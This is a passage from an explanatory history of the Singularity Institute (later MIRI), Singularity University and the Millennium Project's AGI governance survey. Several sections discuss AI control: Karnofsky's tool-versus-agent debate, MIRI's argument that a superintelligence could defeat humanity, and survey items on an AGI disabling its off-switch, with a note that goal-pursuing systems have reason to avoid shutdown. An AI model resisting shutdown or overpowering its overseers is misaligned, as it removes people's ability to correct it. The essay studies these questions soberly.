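| Research | Set out the open problems | A first list by May 2012, and a full technical agenda in 2014 |
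| Research | Recruit researchers, including from mathematics competitions | Workshops for mathematicians from November 2012 |
| Research | Estimate the risk from AI | Some papers in 2012, and later funding for AI Impacts, a forecasting project |
| Outreach | Find sponsors for the Summit and expand it | Two more Summits, then a sale |
| Outreach | Finish Yudkowsky's books on rationality | An e-book of his earlier blog posts in 2015 |
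| Outreach | Redesign the website and keep records of donors | Donor records complete and the website nearly ready by May 2012 |
| Organisation | Move the courses on rationality to a new body | The Center for Applied Rationality, in 2012 |
| Organisation | Have staff log their work | Done by May 2012 |
| Organisation | Publish independently audited accounts | Not done by July 2012 |

The institute did best at fixing its own organisation, which was also the easiest goal to check. Many of the research and outreach actions, such as to "cultivate" an online community or "improve" a web presence, were too vague to be judged failures because they set no target or deadline. In one of its few conditional promises, the institute said it would hire two more researchers and run a two-week summer programme for gifted young mathematicians if annual fundraising rose by $500,000.

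Publishing was one of the plan's top priorities for 2011 and 2012, and Muehlhauser expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. One book chapter from that year, "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012), drew on psychology and neuroscience to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Louie Helm was the institute's director of development, so the same few people were raising money, managing the staff and writing the papers.

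In a discussion of the plan on LessWrong, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), one reader asked why the institute would give up its rationality courses to concentrate on Friendly AI but keep the Summit. Someone replying on the institute's side said that it might eventually give up the Summit too, but that giving up the courses was more urgent. Another reader, who had been disappointed by the institute's interviews with a charity evaluator, liked the plan enough to donate a further $500.

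### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell to find out where donations do the most good, had been curious about the institute for some time. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit*, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He did not think the institute was a good use of donors' money, but said he would attend that year's Summit to learn more.

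Karnofsky published his full critique in May 2012. He argued that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would probably be to make an AI catastrophe more likely.

Karnofsky argued that Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous even if its designers did their best. He put the chance of disaster from switching on the institute's AI above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that the AI was safe. The designers might have written down their values incorrectly, or correctly but without noticing a terrible consequence. The AI might also have a false picture of the world that came to light only after it had acted. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and compared the problem to cryptography, where experts still find mistakes in proofs of security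 after decades of practice.

Karnofsky argued that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool" to distinguish it from an "agent". Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely results and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one but does not drive the car, and has no goal that misleading the driver would serve. Karnofsky thought that most software already worked like this and that a general AI could too. Researchers could then use it to help make agents safe, which might make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary.

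Karnofsky anticipated several replies. One was that an AI able to rewrite its own code would inevitably become an agent, but he thought people could run the process for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. Another was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power. He answered that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security.

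**The theory was probably premature.** Its usefulness depended on AI jumping suddenly from narrow programs to superintelligence. If narrow programs improved steadily instead, they could change the problem so much that any earlier theory would be irrelevant. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

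He had equally serious doubts about the institute's competence. It had few impressive endorsements, and after watching Thiel and Kurzweil speak at Summits, he suspected that even they disagreed with its central argument. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but they had no outstanding achievements to support this and had passed up chances to test themselves. They spent much of their time on things other than AI. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, about 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky concluded that donors who cared about its mission should withhold their money for now.

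### The replies

Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed with much of what it said about management. He reported that the institute had lacked a strategic plan, proper bookkeeping and a working donor database, all of which *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies* recommends. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had asked for their advice before. Two former employees had taken the stolen money. The institute had won court judgments for the full amount but had recovered only several thousand dollars by July 2012. Three or four people now checked its accounts regularly.

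Yudkowsky wrote that he had never been able to run the organisation and had known it. He had kept trying to find other people to do it while he worked on research and writing. He was grateful to donors, whose money had kept the institute going long enough to hire Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser pointed out that most of the repairs had cost very little, and blamed "a gap in general rationality", which was close to Karnofsky's own complaint.

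They conceded less about AI. Yudkowsky argued that the institute was trying to train people who could predict an AI's real-world behaviour from its mathematical description, and that a tool would need such people as much as an agent would. A tool also has hidden dangers. For example, if it ranks plans by a slightly mistaken measure, the top plan may be harmful even though a person carries it out, because nobody can check every consequence of a superintelligence's plan. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more powerful and therefore more profitable, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

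He also thought that Karnofsky's first objection depended on the second. Everybody agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but if no safer alternative existed, not trying would be worse. He answered the objection that the theory was premature by saying that the institute was not committed to one design, and that its experts would have to judge which research was likely to stay relevant. This flexibility made the institute's case harder to test.

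Neither side described later AI very well. The chatbots of the early 2020s answered questions and left people to act on the answers, much as Karnofsky had expected. Companies soon connected the same systems to web browsers and programming tools to let them complete tasks by themselves, largely for the commercial reason Muehlhauser gave. The systems also lack the separate scoring step that Karnofsky pictured, in which a programmer can inspect each option and its score. A user can read a chatbot's explanation of its answer, but that explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

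Karnofsky had changed his position by 2016. He was then running Open Philanthropy, and thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. That September he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, which covered the importance of the risks from advanced AI, the promise of the people and ideas in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible), and how far to rely on measurable results and feedback when judging a project. The last had been central to his case against the institute. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 that year, despite strong reservations about its research, and in 2020 it announced a further $7.7 million over two years.

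### Selling the name

In December 2012 Singularity University, which trains executives, bought the Summit and the institute's name and web address. The two organisations had become easy to confuse. Kurzweil was the main force behind Singularity University and had appeared on the institute's board between about 2007 and 2010. However, a commenter on *The Singularity Wars* who had seen the minutes said Kurzweil was unaware of his seat for most of that time.

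The essay argued that the sale was sensible because most people now used "Singularity" to mean exciting new technology, an attitude that Yudkowsky called "technoyay". The institute had spent years explaining that the word meant something else, and now someone was willing to pay for it. At least one donor also approved. He had found it bizarre that the institute gave stage time to people who disagreed with it, and said he would probably give more now that it had stopped.

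In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The essay praised the new name because it also avoided "artificial intelligence", a phrase that had embarrassed software companies since the field's disappointments of the early 1990s. That benefit disappeared within a few years, as companies began adding "AI" to many of their products.

### The move to mathematics

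MIRI now concentrated on mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), from a discussion with Karnofsky that October, records that Muehlhauser and two colleagues were organising research workshops and that Yudkowsky's next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. Clarifying those problems had been the first action in the institute's plan two years earlier.

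One problem was how an AI could trust a new version of itself. Suppose an AI will replace itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will make its own decisions by proving things, so the old one has to establish that whatever the new one proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove this about itself in general. The AI could hand over to a version that uses a weaker system, but after enough replacements the system would be able to prove very little.

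The November 2012 workshop led to a related result, which the computer scientist Paul Christiano was still developing a year later. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences without contradiction. Christiano and his colleagues showed that a system can nearly do this if it gives each sentence a probability instead of calling it true or false. It can then describe its own probabilities with an error as small as we like, but never zero.

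Later work dealt more directly with behaviour. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed the "quantilizer", an AI that ranks the actions a person might ordinarily take and chooses at random from, say, the best tenth. Each of these actions is then at most ten times as likely as it would be in ordinary behaviour, so the AI's average harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. An AI that always picks the top-scoring action has no such limit, because it might choose something disastrous that a person would almost never do.

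Researchers could make progress on problems like these without a powerful AI to examine. But much of the work assumed a machine that reasons through explicit proofs or ranks its options on a clear scale, and the most capable systems turned out to be neural networks whose reasoning nobody can read in that form. In hindsight, Karnofsky's warning about premature theory looks better than his proposal for tools. In 2020 MIRI acknowledged that the mostly unpublished research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

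### Back to public argument

MIRI announced in January 2024 that it had turned to policy and public communication during the previous year. It now thought that continued AI development would by default lead to human extinction, and that safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It called for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better.

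Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that developers do not directly choose a modern AI's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and the resulting goals may differ from what anyone intended. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep humans alive and would be able to defeat them.

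Many AI researchers reply that developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and correct their methods. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no test on a weak system shows how one strong enough to overpower humanity will behave, and that people may not survive a strong system's first failure. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2012, when he objected to staking the world on a theory that nobody could test first. He concluded that people should build tools, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with present methods.

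In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) argued that a ban was hopeless. Inspectors can track the rare materials and heavy equipment that nuclear weapons require, he explained, but AI research needs only a few computers, and dangerous code is hard to tell from harmless code. The first part of this argument is weaker today, because developers train the most capable systems on vast numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which fill buildings that are hard to hide. The second part still applies, and the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. In 2026 MIRI continues to argue for an international halt and to do some technical research.

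## Singularity University and executive education

Singularity University had already been selling courses to executives for three years when it bought the Singularity Summit in 2012. It has no accreditation and awards no degrees. Since 2013 it has been a for-profit company whose legal name is Singularity Education Group, and it has also traded as SingularityU and Singularity Group. It sold companies a few days of lectures and exercises for their managers, based on Kurzweil's argument about accelerating change.

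### How the school began

Peter Diamandis, who had founded the X Prize Foundation to run competitions for feats such as private spaceflight, got the idea for Singularity University from Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. In 1987 he had helped to start the International Space University, which runs an intensive summer course on everything to do with space. According to Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009), a reporter's account of Singularity University's first summer programme, Diamandis and his co-founder Bob Richards considered adding Kurzweil's ideas to the space course, then decided they needed a separate school. Diamandis approached Kurzweil in late 2007. In September 2008 the organisers held a founding conference at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where they recruited sponsors, including Google.

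Kurzweil announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009, in a talk called *A university for the coming singularity*. Students would live at the NASA site for nine weeks, learn about one another's fields and then work on problems such as poverty, hunger and pandemics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009). The fee was $25,000. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that the founders hoped to attract world leaders and chief executives.

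Later backers included the software company Autodesk, the phone maker Nokia, the biotechnology company Genentech and the Kauffman Foundation, which supports entrepreneurs. Several sold the kinds of technology the school taught about.

The founders knew the name was a risk. Richards worried that people would call the place "the Church of Ray". Salim Ismail, a former Yahoo executive whom Diamandis hired to run it, had not read any of Kurzweil's books. Popular Science's reporter concluded that the connection with Kurzweil was mainly a marketing tool for attracting attention and well-known teachers.

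### The summer programme

About 1,200 people applied for the first summer, and the school admitted 40, from 13 countries. Roughly two dozen had scholarships. If the scholarships covered the whole fee, the other students paid about $400,000 in total, so the programme relied heavily on its sponsors.

Students began the nine weeks with ten hours of lectures a day on fields such as AI and nanotechnology. They then specialised, and finally formed four teams, each of which had to design a project that could affect a billion people within ten years. They had no exams or papers. In a forecasting workshop, the hedge-fund manager Melanie Swan told ten students that a full simulation of a human brain should be possible by 2018 and that people might be able to back up their minds even sooner, but neither happened.

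The projects were much more practical, because a team that wanted to reach a billion people in a decade had to start with existing technology. One was a proposal to print houses in concrete. Another, which became the company Getaround, let people rent out their cars when they were not using them, and had a working iPhone app after a weekend. Getaround raised $250,000 from investors within months and joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2022, but it closed its American car-sharing business in 2025 and never came near a billion users. The programme could evidently help to start a real company, and the billion-person target encouraged students to think big, but it was a poor forecast of how many people their projects would reach.

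The school hoped to enrol 120 people in the second summer. In 2012 it had 80 students from 36 countries, according to Reason's *College of the Future*, a favourable account. From 2015 Google paid $1.5 million a year so that students could attend free.

### What an executive learned

The executive courses began in the autumn of 2009. In *The School of Future Knocks*, a BusinessWeek article, Gibson (2009) described plans for short, intensive workshops that would show senior managers how new technologies destroy some industries and create others. The topics have changed many times since, but the course's four-step argument has stayed much the same.

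The course starts with the exponential curve. Managers who take what Kurzweil called the "intuitive linear" view tend to ignore a new technology while it is small. If a rival product has 1% of a market and gains one percentage point a year, it will have 7% after six years. If its share doubles every year, it will have 64%. In both cases it has 2% after the first year, so an executive who has seen only that year's figures cannot tell which is happening. The school wanted its students to consider the possibility of doubling while they still had time to respond. One course used a series of doublings, 12481632, as its Wi-Fi password.

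The doubling has to stop before the product reaches 100% of the market, so an executive also needs to know when growth will slow, which is much harder to teach. Some of the standard examples were also poor. Gibson repeated Kurzweil's claim that scientists took 15 years to sequence the genome of HIV but less than a month to sequence that of the SARS virus in 2003. French and American teams published the HIV genome in early 1985, less than two years after the virus was discovered. Sequencing had still become about 20 times faster, but Kurzweil's figures imply 180 times.

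The next idea, convergence, is that technologies have their largest effects in combination. Rob Nail, who became chief executive in 2011, told a class that things got most interesting where fields met, such as robotics and medicine. Getaround, for example, needed smartphones, satellite positioning and remote locks at the same time. A manager who follows only her own industry's technology may miss a competitor that combines three others. But convergence also makes dates harder to predict, because a product isn't possible until every technology it needs is ready. In 2009 Ismail said that laboratories were close to working prototypes of printers that could assemble living cells into organs, and asked what the next five years would bring. Printed hearts and kidneys are still not available for transplant.

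In the third step, executives apply all this to their own firms. Diamandis compared his students to makers of horse-drawn buggies who didn't anticipate the car. In the original plan, the head of a company that made silicon solar cells would join a small group studying new materials that might replace silicon. This is probably the most useful part of the course, because executives have to name what could put them out of business, which their own staff may be reluctant to tell them.

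Finally, participants practise strategy. One exercise on the 2026 course is the futures wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn devised in 1971. A group writes a change, such as cheap driverless lorries, in the middle of a sheet of paper. They write its direct effects around it, then the consequences of each effect around that effect. In this example, the direct effects are that freight costs less and haulage firms need fewer drivers. Cheaper freight might lead a food company to close some regional warehouses, while roadside cafés would lose customers because there are fewer drivers. The food company might then see that driverless lorries affect where it should keep its stock as well as how it transports it.

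A futures wheel is good for finding consequences that nobody had considered, but it doesn't show how likely they are. The outer rings are less certain than they look. Even if the central change is certain to happen and each link has a 70% chance of being right, a consequence in the third ring has only about a 34% chance.

In another exercise, teams make an important decision under time pressure, then discover that one of their main assumptions was false. Two days later they test the decision again under new conditions. The course ends with a session called "The Monday Problem", in which everyone prepares a story and a list of actions to take back to the office.

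### How much of it was about AI risk

Very little of the course concerned the Singularity. *On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* (2013), a Wired article about a class held in December 2012, noted that the school did not teach it. The subjects that week included biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics, neuroscience and energy.

In mid-2026, *The Singularity Executive Program*, Singularity University's sales page for the course, listed 23 sessions from a recent class. One of them, "Ethics and Safety for an Exponential Age", was about keeping people in control of AI systems as they become more powerful and autonomous. That session took up about 4% of the time if all the sessions were equally long. A later version of the page lists 25 sessions from another class, and no title or description mentions the safety of advanced AI. The session closest to Kurzweil's Singularity is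 on human biology and covers longer lives and the merging of minds with machines.

Both classes had a workshop in which participants built an AI and then examined how it differed from what they had intended. AI safety researchers study the same problem in much more powerful systems, so an attentive executive could learn something about it from the workshop. Teachers may also have discussed risk in sessions with other titles.

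AI as a business tool received far more attention. About five of the 25 later sessions were mainly about AI, including how it works, how teams can use it and how it affects jobs. Nail, by then the company's former chief executive, taught the session on jobs. Its title ended "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love A.I.", adapted from the title of *Dr. Strangelove*, a film comedy about nuclear war.

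The school therefore taught accelerating change, the version of the Singularity that managers can most easily plan for, and mostly left out the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

### Shorter courses and larger classes

The course has become shorter and the classes larger since 2009. John Mauldin, who writes an investment newsletter, attended an early class and described it in Stockopedia's *The Singularity and our Future*. He joined 44 other participants from 15 countries and a dozen college students, and the days lasted 14 or 15 hours. The figures for 2012 come from the Wired article, and those for 2017 from another classroom report.

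| Year | Length | Paying participants | List price | Income if everyone paid the list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9 days | Up to 40 | $15,000 | $600,000 |
| About 2010 | 7 days | 45 | $15,000 | $675,000 |
| 2012 | 7 days | About 80 | Up to $12,000 | $960,000 |
| 2017 | A week | About 90 | $14,000 | $1.26 million |
| 2026 | 5 days | Up to 120 | $15,900 | $1.91 million |

The figures in the last column are upper limits. The company offers group rates in 2026 but does not publish how many people use them, and earlier classes may also have had discounts. The company also gives 120 as both the maximum and the average class size, which can only be true if every class is full.

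American consumer prices rose by roughly half between 2009 and 2026, so the course as a whole has become cheaper in real terms. But it has shrunk from nine days to five, and the price per day has risen faster than inflation, from about $1,670 to $3,180. Participants now pay for their own hotel rooms, though meals are included. The company's costs, including pay for teachers and staff, are not public.

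A full class in 2026 could bring in more than Google's annual grant for the free summer programme. Two classes a year could bring in at most $3.8 million.

### From nonprofit to company

In August 2012 Singularity University was planning to add conferences, laboratories for start-ups and corporate teams, and a larger network of former students. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity University plans massive upgrade* (2012) reported that the school also wanted to influence elected leaders and other policymakers. The school was already preparing to become a for-profit company, and became one in 2013.

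Singularity University describes itself as a certified California benefit corporation. The directors of such a company have to consider a public benefit as well as shareholders' returns, but the company can still raise money from investors and distribute profits. In early 2018 Singularity University announced $32 million of new investment in a round that Boeing helped to lead.

That February, a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation reported that Google had ended its grant to the school, that 14 staff had lost their jobs, and that some faculty were frustrated with the school's focus on profit. It also described allegations of misconduct, including that a teacher had sexually assaulted a student, that an executive had taken part in a theft, and that staff had faced discrimination.

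Nail (2018), in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, disputed the account of the grant. He wrote that the company had decided to postpone and redesign the summer programme months before Google acted, that Google had reduced its funding because of this, and that the staff had left because they no longer had a programme to run. He added that Google was still supporting another of the school's projects for start-ups. In both accounts, Google cut its funding for the summer programme and 14 people lost their jobs, but the order differs. The free programme that ended had been the part of the school most clearly devoted to poverty, hunger and disease.

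Nail replied that many of the misconduct allegations concerned the earlier nonprofit and people who had since left. He also said outside audits had repeatedly found the company's employment practices compliant, though he did not name the auditors. The distinction between the nonprofit and the company is weaker than he suggested, because he had been chief executive of both.

The chief executive left in November 2019 after eight years in charge. Erik Anderson, the executive chairman, emailed the faculty about the departure and plans to cut more jobs, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. The company also moved out of the NASA site that year.

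In January 2021, during California's stay-at-home order, Diamandis led a mostly maskless event in Santa Monica for Abundance360, a membership programme he had founded that is now part of Singularity University. COVID-19 spread among those present. MIT Technology Review reported that he then tried to sell them treatments that a Stanford professor of law and medicine called "quackery".

### The business in 2026

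As of 2026 the company is still privately held, and Aaron Vaccaro is its president. It runs the executive course in California and sells online lessons, which began with an "Exponential Primer" taught by Diamandis (Singularity University, 2025). Local partners run events under its name in other countries, including recent summits in Spain, Brazil, India and South Africa.

The South African summit is one of the largest. The organisers claim more than 1,500 delegates and 40 international speakers for 2026, in an account that the Mail & Guardian (2026) published as partner content. Old Mutual, a financial services group, was the main partner, and Google Cloud was a sponsor. One speaker asked the audience what they would build "if intelligence were almost free". Others talked about AI systems that carry out office work, robotics in schools, quantum computing and new cancer treatments. The programme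 also covered security and digital trust, but in their seven lessons from the event the organisers mostly encouraged people to pick a problem and start using AI on it.

The same South African partner relaunched its executive course in June 2026. Bizcommunity's *Singularity relaunches Executive Programme for a new era of leadership* describes four separate days over a year, covering how to find uses for AI, design rules for it, put it to work and expand what succeeds. Mic Mann, who runs the partner with Shayne Mann, said, "Short interventions create awareness, but not nuanced understanding." This is a fair criticism of the five-day programme in California, though he had a reason to make it because he was selling a longer course.

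### Did it prepare anyone?

Singularity University drew criticism before its first class. Gibson quoted the technology analyst Peter Glaskowsky, who expected "a painful muddle of science and science fiction", and reported that some bloggers saw the school as a playground for rich people in Silicon Valley. Scientists doubted that progress would stay exponential or that anyone could soon copy the workings of the brain. These objections apply more to Kurzweil's forecasts than to the executive course, which mostly left out the forecasts for 2045.

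Jamais Cascio, who co-wrote the *Metaverse Roadmap*, proposed an alternative curriculum for the school. He has long objected that talk of the Singularity treats technology as something that happens to people, when its effects depend on political and social choices. A course that moves from one technology to the next is open to this criticism, because it encourages managers to ask what is coming and how to profit from it more than what they or their governments should allow. The recent courses address this slightly. The earlier of the two 2026 lists includes a negotiation exercise about privacy and the social good, and the later one has a session on how countries compete over AI and computer chips.

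Others complained that the school had little to do with the Singularity. That is largely true, but it is a fault only if customers wanted to learn about superhuman intelligence. Ismail had promised to concentrate on "the science, not the science fiction". When the New York Times published a long article about the school in June 2010, he replied in *The New York Times explained* (2010) that the article's narrow focus might distract readers from the core goal of using technology to solve global problems. An executive with a factory to run can do more with a week on robotics and energy than with a week on what might follow the Singularity. The name is still misleading, though, and a participant could easily go home believing she had prepared for the Singularity when she had mainly learned to adopt new products sooner.

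John Hagel and John Seely Brown, who led a research centre at the consulting firm Deloitte, made the best case for the school's teaching methods in *When the professor works at Google* (2013). They admired its use of part-time teachers who worked in the fields they taught. The school brought in 160 guest lecturers a year and replaced 40% of them the next, and some subjects changed by as much as 85% annually. This turnover kept the material up to date in a way few universities could match, but it also made people less likely to go back and check the previous year's predictions.

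Participants were paying to meet people as well as to hear lectures. When a reporter visited for an account that appeared in the Mail & Guardian, the audience included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the astronaut Buzz Aldrin arrived later that day. The group work did not suit everyone. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of futurism, highlighted an anecdote from the New York Times article about an executive who refused to join another robot design exercise because his group would not listen to him.

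The company says that more than 15,000 people have taken the executive course, that 92% of attendees found it good for their personal or professional development, and that 80% were able to apply what they learned in their organisations. It does not say how many people answered, or how long after the course they were asked. Attendees also have a reason to think the course was worthwhile, because they or their employers spent $15,900 on it. "Able to apply" could mean anything from making a major change to giving colleagues a short presentation.

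None of these accounts, favourable or hostile, includes independent evidence that participants changed their firms' plans. The school could have collected some. Mauldin mentioned that his class had many more applicants than places, so a researcher could have compared the later investments of firms whose managers got in with those of similar firms whose managers did not.

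## The Millennium Project and the United Nations

The Millennium Project mostly tries to reach governments and the United Nations (UN), whereas Singularity University sold its courses to companies. It is a nonprofit network of futurists based in Washington, DC. Jerome Glenn, who devised the futures wheel, co-founded the project and runs it. According to its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the project has more than 70 local groups, called nodes, which hold discussions in their own countries. The nodes also recruit people for the project's studies. Most of these studies have covered subjects other than AI, such as water, energy and organised crime.

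Glenn submitted *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* to the UN, which was preparing the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. He explained in the paper that he had turned to AGI because governments had written principles for narrow AI, which does particular kinds of task, but had paid little attention to the "initial conditions" for AGI. He thought these conditions would determine whether a later superintelligence benefited humanity. Vinge had used the same phrase in 1993, but Glenn also wanted a global system of governance to enforce the conditions.

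### Questions for 55 experts

The Millennium Project's study of AGI has three phases. In the first, the Project put 22 questions to 55 people it called AGI leaders, from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia. *Presentation of the Report Phase 1 by the Millennium Project* (Heinonen and Pättikangas, 2023) gives the main themes as how AGI might emerge, what values it should have, and how people could control and govern it. Some experts gave interviews and others wrote their answers. Because each chose which questions to address, the method is good for collecting issues but can't show how common a view is, even among the 55.

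The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, helped pay for this phase, according to The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023). The organisers announced the results in a press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (August 2023), and called for a UN convention and an AGI agency. They therefore already favoured both when they asked a larger group what such an agency should do.

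### The Delphi survey

The second phase was a real-time Delphi survey, which replaces the usual rounds of questions with a single questionnaire. The questionnaire was online from 15 November to 31 December 2023, and participants could revise their answers as often as they liked. In *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi*, Di Berardo (2023) promised not to attach names to answers unless participants signed them, which makes it easier to disagree with prominent experts.

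The nodes and other contacts recruited AI experts, politicians, lawyers, diplomats, ethicists and futurists. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. About 39% came from Europe, 22% from North America and 3% from Africa. The published list of participants includes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, as well as two people from Singularity University and two science-fiction writers. It includes nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The full results are in The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).

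Later descriptions make the group of participants sound larger or more expert. The Millennium Project now says that 335 people assessed the proposals, a figure that seems to include those who signed in but did not answer. The publisher of Glenn's 2025 book on the study refers to 300 "AGI experts", though many participants worked in other fields.

Participants rated 41 possible rules on a scale that went up to 10. The organisers ranked the rules by the share of participants who gave each one a 9 or a 10, so an 8 counted the same as a 3. The table shows the four highest-ranked rules, the three lowest and two from the middle.

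| Proposal | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its human-controlled off-switch or prevent people from intervening | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| An AGI must not let unauthorised people or machines operate or change it | 73% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| Developers must comply with a possible UN convention on AGI | 57% |
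| Countries license AGI systems | 39% |
| Software inside every AGI allows continuous auditing | 29% |
| An AGI has a rich capacity for self-reflection and compassion | 29% |
| A UN agency learns from the checks in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

None of the 41 rules was a ban or pause on building AGI, which MIRI now wants. The questions about licensing and rules covered only non-military systems, which several participants considered a serious gap. One expected unregulated military research to produce AGI first, in which case a civilian agency would be of little use.

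Glenn himself relies on an idea similar to the lowest-rated proposal, learning from weapons treaties. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that fear of nuclear war led countries to agree on how to manage the arms race, and that fear of an AGI race should do the same. Few of his participants were as interested in the precedent. One objected that inspectors could physically examine weapons but would find AGI much harder to check. Nevertheless, the study's summary of recommendations lists the proposal first among those for the UN, without mentioning that participants rated it lowest.

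### How opinions become a ranking

Survey respondents also rated how effective five models of global governance would be. One was a UN agency for AGI that would share some of its work with existing UN bodies and the World Trade Organization. Of the 184 people who rated it, 25 chose "very high", 60 "high", 54 "50/50", 33 "low" and 12 "very low". The organisers ranked the five models by the combined share of "very high" and "high" ratings, which was 46% (85 people) for the UN agency. They printed 47% because they added two percentages that they had already rounded.

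The next table adds two other ways to score the same answers. The average counts "very low" as 1 and "very high" as 5.

| Model | High or very high | Very high only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 17% | 3.43 |
| A UN AGI agency that shares work with other bodies | 46% | 14% | 3.29 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 16% | 3.26 |
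| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 14% | 3.07 |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 13% | 3.16 |

The UN agency came second under the organisers' rule, but decentralised AGI overtakes it if only "very high" answers are counted. If the answers are averaged, the last two models change places. The margins are also tiny, and decentralised AGI would have come second if three of the agency's 85 supporters had chosen "50/50" instead. This gives a government little guidance, because the group liked two nearly opposite models about equally.

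A clear lead would still only show agreement among the participants. People who accept an invitation from a network that favours international cooperation may be more hopeful about a UN agency than, for example, chip manufacturers or defence ministries. Participants also didn't always mean the same thing by a number. One gave a proposal for UN software inside AGI systems a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Another gave an unrealistic proposal a 7 because it was worth striving for, and gave monitoring for early signs of superintelligence a 10 mainly because a high score would make people more likely to discuss it.

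Three-quarters of participants strongly wanted an AGI that could not disable its off-switch, but the survey did not establish how to build one. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, since it cannot achieve the goal afterwards, and engineers have to overcome this. Participants also warned that attackers might use the switch, or that turning off an AGI could be disastrous if a hospital depended on it. Such comments are probably more useful than the rankings, because someone drafting a law can act on a specific objection.

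Only 39% of participants rated licensing highly, even though they were asked what to include on the assumption that there would be a UN agency and national licences. One participant wrote that there was no way to enforce any licensing. The Millennium Project (2024) nonetheless asked American policymakers that June for draft legislation on a national licensing system. It also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to prepare simulations that would test an AGI's safety before a licence was granted.

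### The scenarios

For the third phase, Glenn, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote five scenarios of AGI governance up to 2035, ranging from failure to success. When The Millennium Project (2024) announced the first drafts in July 2024, all but Goertzel held posts in its network. Goertzel founded SingularityNET, which had appeared in the Delphi survey as an example of decentralised development.

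A scenario's author has to decide what happens if one country licenses its developers and its neighbour doesn't. The ratings could not test this, because participants rated each rule separately. A weakness of scenarios is that the author controls every character, whereas in a game, such as RAND's exercises on AGI, other players can do something unexpected. Four insiders may also share assumptions that none of them will question. The Millennium Project (2026) released the scenarios with the rest of the study in August 2026, two years after the first drafts and only nine years before the scenarios end.

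### A report for former presidents

The study's most prominent result was that the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) invited Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The council is made up of former presidents of the assembly and is not officially part of the UN. In April 2025 it was still hoping for permanent observer status, according to the final draft of its *Bratislava Declaration* (2025).

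The other eight panel members were Renan Araujo, Yoshua Bengio, Joon Ho Kwak, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn, Mariana Todorova, José Jaime Villalobos and Lan Xue. Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. Tallinn had spoken at the Singularity Summit and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had helped fund the first phase of Glenn's study. All of them took part in a personal capacity, so Xue and Bengio did not represent China and Canada.

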